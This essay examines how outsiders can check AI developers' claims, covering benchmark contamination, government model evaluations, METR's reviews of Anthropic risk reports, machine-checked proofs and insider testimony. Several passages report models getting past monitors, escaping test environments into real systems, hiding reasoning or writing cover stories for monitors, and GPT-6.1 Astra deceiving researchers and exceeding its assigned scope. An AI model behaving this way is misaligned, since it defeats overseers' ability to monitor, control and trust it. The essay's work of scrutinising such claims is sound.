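In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi founded, released the reasoning model K2 Think. Cheng, Fan and colleagues claimed in *K2-Think* that it achieved "frontier performance" with only 32 billion parameters, matching or beating much larger models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The claim was valuable to the United Arab Emirates, a small country that wants to be an AI power.

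Researchers at ETH Zurich soon replied with *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that MBZUAI's training data included at least 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-Math-Hard, one of the maths benchmarks, and about 22% of the problems in a programming benchmark. K2 Think also had three attempts at each problem, with a second model choosing among the answers, while its rivals had one. The comparison used gpt-oss at its medium setting, although it reasons better at its high setting.

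The first objection is the most damaging, because of how the maths average was put together. These are the scores that Cheng and colleagues reported:

| | K2 Think | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent contests (90 problems) | 82% | 85% |
| Omni-Math-Hard (173 problems) | 61% | 58% |
| All 263 problems | 68.0% | 67.2% |

K2 Think was behind on the contests and came out ahead overall only because of Omni-Math-Hard, which supplied two-thirds of the problems. Its overall lead was about two problems, so the lead disappears if having seen 87 of the test problems in training helped it solve even three more. When the ETH researchers ran the model themselves, they found it respectable for its size but well short of the larger models.

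MBZUAI's next version at least addresses the contamination. The announcement, *K2 Think V2*, lists "decontamination against key evaluation benchmarks" among the improvements to the training data, though it isn't a direct reply to ETH. It also describes the new model as "fully sovereign", whereas the first K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

The ETH researchers could find the overlap only because MBZUAI had named its training data and published the model. A company that disclosed neither could have made the same mistake without any outsider knowing, so the developers that critics catch are to some extent the more open ones.

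### What "from scratch" meant in South Korea

South Korea's national AI programme required teams to build their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs an AI start-up, made the first accusation against one of the teams, wrongly claiming that another start-up, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had compared the two models' "LayerNorm" parameters, which rescale the signals passing through a model, and found a similarity of 96.8% in some parts.

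That sounds conclusive, but it isn't. These parameters normally start at 1 and training moves them only modestly. For two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, the usual measure of similarity comes to about

1 / (1 + s²)

With s = 0.18, that is 97%. Two models with nothing in common could easily look this similar, so Ko needed to check how similar GLM was to models that nobody suspected.

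Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed its training records. Such records are good evidence of whether a model was copied, because a model trained from scratch starts by guessing at random and a copy doesn't. Ko apologised soon afterwards.

Later complaints concerned code. Upstage faced a charge that it had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. According to Digital Today, Upstage replied that it had reused open-source code from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a licence that permits this, and that it had corrected the wording to credit the source. SK Telecom faced a similar complaint that its model resembled one of DeepSeek's. Digital Today reports that the company said the similarity was in the code for running the model, and that this code had no bearing on whether it had built the model from scratch.

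Naver's case was different because the component it borrowed from Alibaba's Qwen contained trained parameters. Naver responded that it had developed the core engine entirely by itself, Digital Today reports, but the ministry still dropped the company. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), LG's research arm came first, and Upstage and SK Telecom also advanced.

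In practice, a team could borrow code but not trained parameters. This rule is sensible and also convenient, because outsiders can compare published parameters but would find it much harder to show that a team had trained its model on a Chinese model's answers.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in autumn 2025, starting with several from DeepSeek. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced that the DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and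 shortsighted".

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It found the model weaker at hacking and programming than leading American models, even older ones such as GPT-5, but better than any earlier model with freely downloadable parameters. In 2026, CAISI tested the model's successor, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

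CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is the most useful one for checking a developer's claims about itself. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of the scores behind CAISI's conclusion are below.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
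|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

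p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this to all the results puts the models on a common scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek seems to have reported its results selectively rather than published false scores. CAISI reproduced the one score it checked, and V4 did match or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the science and maths tests. But DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI says it chose its own without regard to the results.

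There may also be some contamination, since V4 was 5 points behind Opus on the public programming test and 16 points behind on PortBench, which is secret. But PortBench asks a model to translate whole programs from one language to another, and V4 may be worse at that.

The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so a single hacking test counted as much as three maths tests combined, and it estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Other reasonable choices could have produced an estimate of five or eleven months, but probably not zero, given the scores on the secret tests.

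### A testing centre under the White House

An agency has a reason to find that Chinese models are behind when its minister announces that American AI dominates. The V4 evaluation contains some evidence that CAISI resisted this pressure. It found that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the finding on cost that Lutnick's department had publicised the year before.

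The centre's position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The centre, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

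Critics told the AP that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP did not report that anyone had changed a result, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

If pressure does affect the centre's work, it probably won't push every result the same way. The White House would presumably welcome a report that a Chinese model is far behind. A report that an American model can help to make weapons might be less welcome, or it might be useful against a company the White House is already fighting. Readers can check some of the centre's results, since anybody can run V4 on the public tests. PortBench is secret, which prevents developers from training on it but also means that readers can't rerun it and have to trust the people who report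 its scores.

The end of publication probably matters more than the new reporting line. Outsiders can compare a biased report with other people's tests, but when a centre publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it found something alarming, found nothing, or had too few staff to look.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can check a developer's risk claim by reading the argument for it and judging whether the evidence supports it, since they can't rerun the claim as they would a benchmark. Ideally, they also see evidence that the public doesn't have. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, did several such reviews for Anthropic in 2026.

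Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The section on misalignment argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic therefore concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

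In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

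The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for their agreement matters for judging later models. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, the next model trained the same way may be safe too. But safety that depends on a model not being capable enough to do much harm won't last as models improve, and Anthropic's models had kept improving since July.

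Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who had only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. This doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better, since descriptions of how a model got past its monitors would also help anyone who wanted to do it again.

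The veto is less of a problem here than it seems, because a company using it to protect its image would probably have blocked this review. But outsiders wouldn't know about a blocked review, so they can't tell how representative the published ones are.

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring on a different risk, that models might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found that the report didn't show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

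By November METR had much better access. It saw extensive non-public data before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new terms also let it tell readers whether redactions had removed anything important, and it said they had. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions, but the redactions, "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

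METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The October reviewers could publish everything they wanted to say, but they saw only one document. The November team saw far more but couldn't publish most of what persuaded it, so readers have to take its better-informed opinion largely on METR's word. METR has less reason than Anthropic to be reassuring, since it isn't selling the models. It does need developers to keep giving it access, which might make it more polite, but the phrase "far from adequate" suggests that the effect isn't large.

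### Abilities that a test can miss

A developer that overstates its model's ability usually names the test and the score, so outsiders can rerun the test and check the claim. When a developer understates its model's ability, outsiders have no comparable test to rerun. If a developer says that its model can't plan a cyberattack, a single success would refute the claim, but someone has to find the right prompt and software first, and the developer has no reason to help.

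Failures prove much less than successes do. If a model fails at all of 38 attempts at some task, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 8%. A rate near that limit could still allow a lot of harm if thousands of people use the model. The limit also applies only to the tester's own prompts and tools, and another tester might get the model to succeed more often. A model might also fail on purpose. Released models often refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal tells the tester about the model's safeguards, not about what it could do without them.

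Even specialist evaluators now run out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of a model's abilities. Before Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment about the model's upper limit partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading nuanced instructions, and partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, the developer it was checking.

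An outside test therefore shows only the minimum a released model can do, and it shows nothing about a model that outsiders can't use. Outsiders couldn't use Anthropic's Model 2 in July, and customers couldn't have learned what it could do by using Mythos 5. Developers can invite outsiders to test their internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a developer that wanted to hide a model could decline.

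Outside tests work fairly well for detecting exaggerated claims by a state-backed institute, as happened with MBZUAI. They are weakest at detecting understatement, which some political pressure rewards.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers evidence that avoids many of these problems. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open questions and to write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program can check every step. Readers can accept such a proof without trusting the developer, the model or a human referee, as long as they trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

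Contamination in the usual sense is also impossible, because nobody had the answer. A proof is valid no matter how many attempts the model needed or how many variants failed, though the number of attempts gives some indication of the cost of finding it.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), an article in Live Science, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Even someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate everything has to accept that the theorem is true.

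Lean checks the proof but not the account of how it was produced, including the figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours. That account is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

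If Buckmaster is right, this is a new form of contamination. The model, or the people directing it, may have known the idea that made the answer reachable, even though the model didn't see the answer itself. The proof would then show what AI agents can do with a good human idea, which is impressive but a different capability from coming up with the idea. Neither side is neutral, since Buckmaster's co-author works for OpenAI's main rival.

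Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof in November, for the harder case with no outside force. They had a great deal of help from AI, so the question of how much the humans contributed applies to their proof too. Other developers make claims about human contribution that no proof checker can test. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of its new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, with no human input, but the algorithm works whether or not people helped.

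This evidence firmly supports public statements about the minimum a developer's people and models can do together, but it leaves uncertain how much each contributed. Outsiders could reduce that uncertainty by giving the same model a new open problem and watching what it does without help. OpenAI could also publish the agents' complete logs, but outsiders would have to trust that they were complete.

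## Resignations, leaks and anonymous accounts

Outsiders rarely see a developer's complete logs, but people who worked there can describe what they saw and what their managers say in private. These accounts are the most direct evidence of what developers actually believe. However, they depend on the speaker's memory and motives, and outsiders usually can't check them with anyone else who was present.

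### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

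In the most relevant post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He added that he had heard the same people "express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces the post). This is direct testimony that they are more afraid in private than they sound in public. It doesn't show how much more, because Coxon named no executive in the post and quoted no private estimate. He also didn't blame the government. An executive might want to sound sensible to officials, customers or journalists, so in the earlier notation the testimony concerns P and C together.

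Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there for four months (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), put it at six weeks. Either way, Coxon spent most of his three years at OpenAI rather than Anthropic, and had little time to compare what Anthropic's executives said inside the company with what they said outside it.

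Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried that it would have to. That admission weakens his complaint but makes him more credible, since someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left it out.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade in a reply to Coxon's post about private fear. The reply began, "Jacob is correct here." Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was posting in a personal capacity. Both men posted under their own names while still working for the company.

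Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the fear exists, but it is less clear that they confirmed that executives soften it in public. Hubinger's "correct here" might cover the whole of Coxon's post, but he went on to discuss only staff beliefs and Anthropic's lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence. Neither he nor Marks described an executive telling a reporter one thing and a colleague another, so their replies add very little to Coxon's word on that point.

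The leaders of both companies had also been giving frightening warnings in public, even if they were softening their views. Amodei's 25% estimate dates from September 2025. Days before the resignation, according to Axios, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules to slow it.

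On 12 September Amodei published an essay about slowing down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). But they differed on the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A chief executive has more reason to distort his views on the remedy than on the danger, because the remedy costs his company money. But many people who don't run a company also think a ban would be a mistake, so the disagreement is poor evidence that Amodei was hiding anything.

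### A cascade or a common cause

According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken up within 72 hours. Time stamps on four of the replies show their order.

| Time after Coxon's thread | Who | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 23 min | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction is more than 10% likely within a decade |
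| 4 h 38 min | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | He has no figure for extinction but finds the pace "frankly terrifying" |
| 16 h 11 min | Anna Wang, Anthropic | The worry is common among her peers |
| 21 h 20 min | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Staff are scared, and it isn't marketing |

Wolfe, who works for a different company, was replying to Hubinger's post rather than Coxon's. This fits the theory that a senior person's candour makes it easier for the next person to speak.

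The replies would also have clustered without a cascade, because Coxon had given everyone something to reply to. Insiders had also just lived through the same alarming summer, when models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees had already signed the July letter calling for tools to slow AI down, according to Nolan, so Coxon's colleagues were hardly the first to speak.

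Coxon's thread spread fast partly because its publicity was arranged in advance. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. People who want to make a public statement when they leave a job often brief a reporter first. This arrangement can't explain why current employees agreed with the thread.

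Showing that this was a cascade would require evidence that the people who replied had been holding back, such as an old message in which one of them said she would speak if others did. Nobody has published such evidence. A shared shock plus a good opportunity explains the replies about as well as a cascade does.

If there was a cascade, it was far from universal, since employees who talked to reporters about unreleased models in November still wanted anonymity. Their reason may have been confidentiality more than fear. An employee can publish her opinion about extinction without revealing a company secret, but not an internal test result.

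### What the forfeited equity shows

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Anthropic was weeks away from going public, so he probably gave up a lot of money. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their stock.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, which makes his warning close to a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker and is therefore harder to explain as self-serving. It also rules out the idea that he was trying to make his own shares more valuable. However, he could have left without saying anything, so the loss of the shares was separate from any harm he suffered by speaking. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports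 that he was quitting the industry altogether, so that harm may have been smaller for him than for someone who wanted another job in it.

He also still owns shares in OpenAI. If alarm leads to a pause, the shares will lose value, and his warning will have cost him money there too. If alarm is good advertising, as some critics believe, they will gain value. His remaining shares are therefore not enough to settle the argument about his motives, because whether he gains or loses depends on which side is right.

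Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can take up the offer, so he lost nothing by making it. Coxon's actual loss is better evidence of sincerity. Neither is evidence that the danger is real, because people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

### Salesmanship or sincere error

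One charge critics make against the warnings is that they are insincere. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) mentions sceptics who see talk of danger as a way to make products seem all-powerful. Others suspect that the companies want higher valuations or, as Sacks did, that they want rules that suit them. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) points out that the warnings grew urgent just as the companies were about to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his own company was winning it.

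The critics can find some support in Amodei's essay. He writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he wants governments to require other leading developers to accept the outside evaluators that Anthropic is inviting in. A company in the lead could make the same proposal for selfish reasons or because it can't safely slow down alone.

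The charge fits Hubinger much less well, since admitting that his employer has no plan is unlikely to help sell its shares. The company didn't rush to exploit the attention either. The Next Web found no response from the company the day after the resignation, and paddo describes the later official statement as boilerplate about strong safeguards.

The other charge is that insiders are sincere but wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport suspects that they hold a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation. He argues that the danger comes from one kind of system, an AI agent that runs for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and that the companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) blames the atmosphere inside the companies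 for Coxon's beliefs.

These two charges can't both be true of the same person. If Hubinger has absorbed an ideology, he means what he says, and B is high even if the true risk is low. Newport and Hamiel's argument therefore supports Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. But it also makes the replies weaker evidence of danger. If a dozen colleagues picked up the same idea from each other, their agreement adds little evidence that the idea is true.

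### The November account

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, or to train them at all. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

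Neither company denied any of this in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These answers are consistent with the sources' account, but companies often avoid denying some details for fear of seeming to confirm the rest, so the lack of a denial is only weak evidence for it.

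Outsiders can check parts of the story. The claim that the companies hold much stronger models is solid, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claim about weak control has some support from METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. Outsiders cannot check how many employees "many" refers to.

The complaint about executives seems inconsistent with Marks's remark in September that the most senior people worry most. Perhaps Marks meant senior researchers and the sources meant the people who set release dates. Executives may also share the fear but act on it less than their staff would like, which would look much like indifference to the staff. Six days after Mills's article, Amodei published a second essay, in which he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that he believed AI could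 be built safely. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Some of Mills's sources would disagree too, but others thought the problem could be fixed. Amodei's optimism therefore puts him on one side of an internal argument and doesn't show that he was misrepresenting his staff's findings.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

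On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI confirmed this within hours and explained its decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, by Jain's account, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's report as saying that the model didn't follow instructions, tried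 to deceive researchers and exceeded its assigned tasks.

The two accounts agree on substance and differ mainly in tone. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, while "lied, cheated" suggests a scandal. Figures for how often the model and its predecessor deceived testers would show which description is fairer. OpenAI publishes results like these for models it releases. For the predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, along with outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Developers write such documents for releases, so outsiders tend to learn least about the models that failed.

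Admitting that a flagship model is deceptive hurts a company, so Jain's explanation is more believable than a reassurance would have been. But the admission did less harm than it would have a day earlier, because the Journal had already broken the news. The decision also helped OpenAI's reputation. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company for it and thought it lent weight to OpenAI's calls for slower development, but objected that a private company shouldn't be making such a choice.

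A company can shelve a model's release and still use the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. The company had not said that the "scrapped" model was switched off.

### Private documents beside public ones

A document written at the time is more reliable than memories of what an executive said, which can shift after a resignation. The document is more useful if it can be compared with a public statement on the same subject, but such pairs are rare. Amodei's leaked message and apology during the Pentagon dispute were about politics and a rival rather than AI capabilities.

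Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has provided better opportunities to compare public statements with private ones. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work. Weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk and others that as OpenAI got closer to building AI it would make sense to be less open, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to show that Musk had known this. In private notes from 2017, which became evidence in the case, another co-founder, Greg Brockman, worried that professing commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to have been a lie if they formed a for-profit company three months later.

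In both documents, a person notices that a public message differs from a private plan, which no resignation letter has shown. But the documents are about the company's structure and policy, so they can't show that anyone misstated what a model could do. Each side in a lawsuit also quotes the passages that help it. OpenAI complained that Musk had taken Brockman's notes out of context, and readers need the surrounding pages to judge that.

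In December 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. If the four were right, OpenAI was disclosing its findings selectively, and outsiders could not have detected this by comparing its published papers. The missing drafts would settle whether this happened, but they might not show whether the pressure was political or commercial, because job losses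 are both politically sensitive and bad for sales.

The letter about Huawei's Pangu models shows how an anonymous accusation and technical evidence can support each other, and the limits of that support. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis claiming that one Pangu model's parameters closely resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's research lab denied basing the model on another company's and said it was trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Within days, somebody who claimed to belong to the Pangu team published a letter alleging that colleagues under pressure to catch up had copied rivals' models and passed them off as original work.

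Huawei had a political reason to deny copying, since Beijing wants home-grown models on home-grown chips. Unlike most anonymous accounts, the letter named particular models, which anyone with the parameters can examine. But its author wrote after the HonestAGI analysis appeared and could have borrowed from it, so the two may not be independent. A high similarity score also proves little by itself, as Ko's mistaken charge against Upstage showed.

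### Who speaks and who gets quoted

Nobody chooses leakers at random. Suppose that a reporter talks to 24 employees of a developer and 20 of them think its new model is too dangerous to release (the numbers are invented). What share of the whole staff agrees depends on how much likelier alarmed employees are to talk:

odds among all staff = odds among sources ÷ r

where r is an alarmed employee's chance of talking divided by a calm one's. The odds among the sources are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1.

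| r | Share of staff who are alarmed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20% |

Calm employees have little reason to talk to journalists, which tends to make alarmed employees overrepresented among sources. But if the company punishes alarm and tolerates optimism, alarmed employees may be less willing to talk than calm ones, and could be underrepresented. An outsider who doesn't know how likely each group is to talk can conclude little more than that a sizeable group is worried. More interviews wouldn't help, because 240 sources recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

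Reporters and readers then filter these accounts further. By the time Zeteo collected the September posts, Hubinger's had about 40 million views, while the post in which Wolfe declined to give a figure for extinction had about half a million. Hubinger is better known and posted earlier, but a stark number also spreads more widely than an admission of uncertainty. Someone who read only the most shared posts would have thought insiders were more certain than they were.

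Many articles may also rely on very few sources. The accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems by Ray, Gangwar, Kanchwala and Jackson all go back to the Journal's report and Jain's statement. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* explains that Coxon's views reached the public through both the Journal and his thread; Coxon was the source of both. Accounts inside companies can also depend on one person. Sutskever testified in 2025 that much of the evidence in his memo to OpenAI's board about Altman's honesty had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had believed her without checking parts of it with the people concerned.

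If a listener gives an allegation a 10% chance of being true, and each independent witness triples the odds, four independent witnesses raise the probability to 90%. If all four are repeating what one person told them, it rises only to 25%.

### Making testimony easier to trust

Reporters could remove some of this uncertainty without exposing anyone. Mills's "more than two dozen" would be more informative if readers knew how many people she had approached, how many had refused, and how many had disagreed with the rest. Reporters could also say how many sources saw a test result themselves and whether they worked in different teams. That would be hard at a small company, where a description like "one of three people who ran the test" almost identifies the source.

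Insiders' claims are easier to check when they are specific. If an insider says that a named model escaped its test environment on a certain date, the company has something definite to deny and an auditor has something to look up, which isn't true of a claim like "staff are scared." *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) similarly asks forecasters to define the event clearly, state their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% could at least say whether she means extinction or something milder, and by when.

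To show a gap between public and private statements, a witness needs to compare the same executive's answers to the same question in both settings at about the same time. Dated notes from an internal meeting, compared with an interview from that week, would be much stronger evidence than Coxon's general recollection. Notes taken independently by two people would be stronger still.

An employee who isn't ready to speak publicly can still create a record that will later prove when she wrote down what she knows. She writes her account and computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the text. She publishes only the hash. If she releases the account years later, anyone can verify that she wrote it before the events that seem to confirm it. She could cheat by publishing hashes of many different predictions and revealing only the one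 that came true, so she would need to register a single account with a lawyer or another outside body. The method can't show that her account is accurate, and her protection from her employer when she publishes it depends on whistleblower law.

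## Statements made under legal penalty

Readers should treat a company statement that could bring a fine or a lawsuit differently from an interview, though interviews and social media posts carry some legal risk too. In 2018 Elon Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle charges over his tweet that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. But forecasts about AI are hard to prove false, and regulators rarely try.

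### Why penalties produce vague documents

A penalty deters a lie if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by falsely saying its model resists hackers, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. Any fine above $50 million would make the expected penalty larger than the gain, and a reader who knows the developer faces such a fine has more reason to believe the claim.

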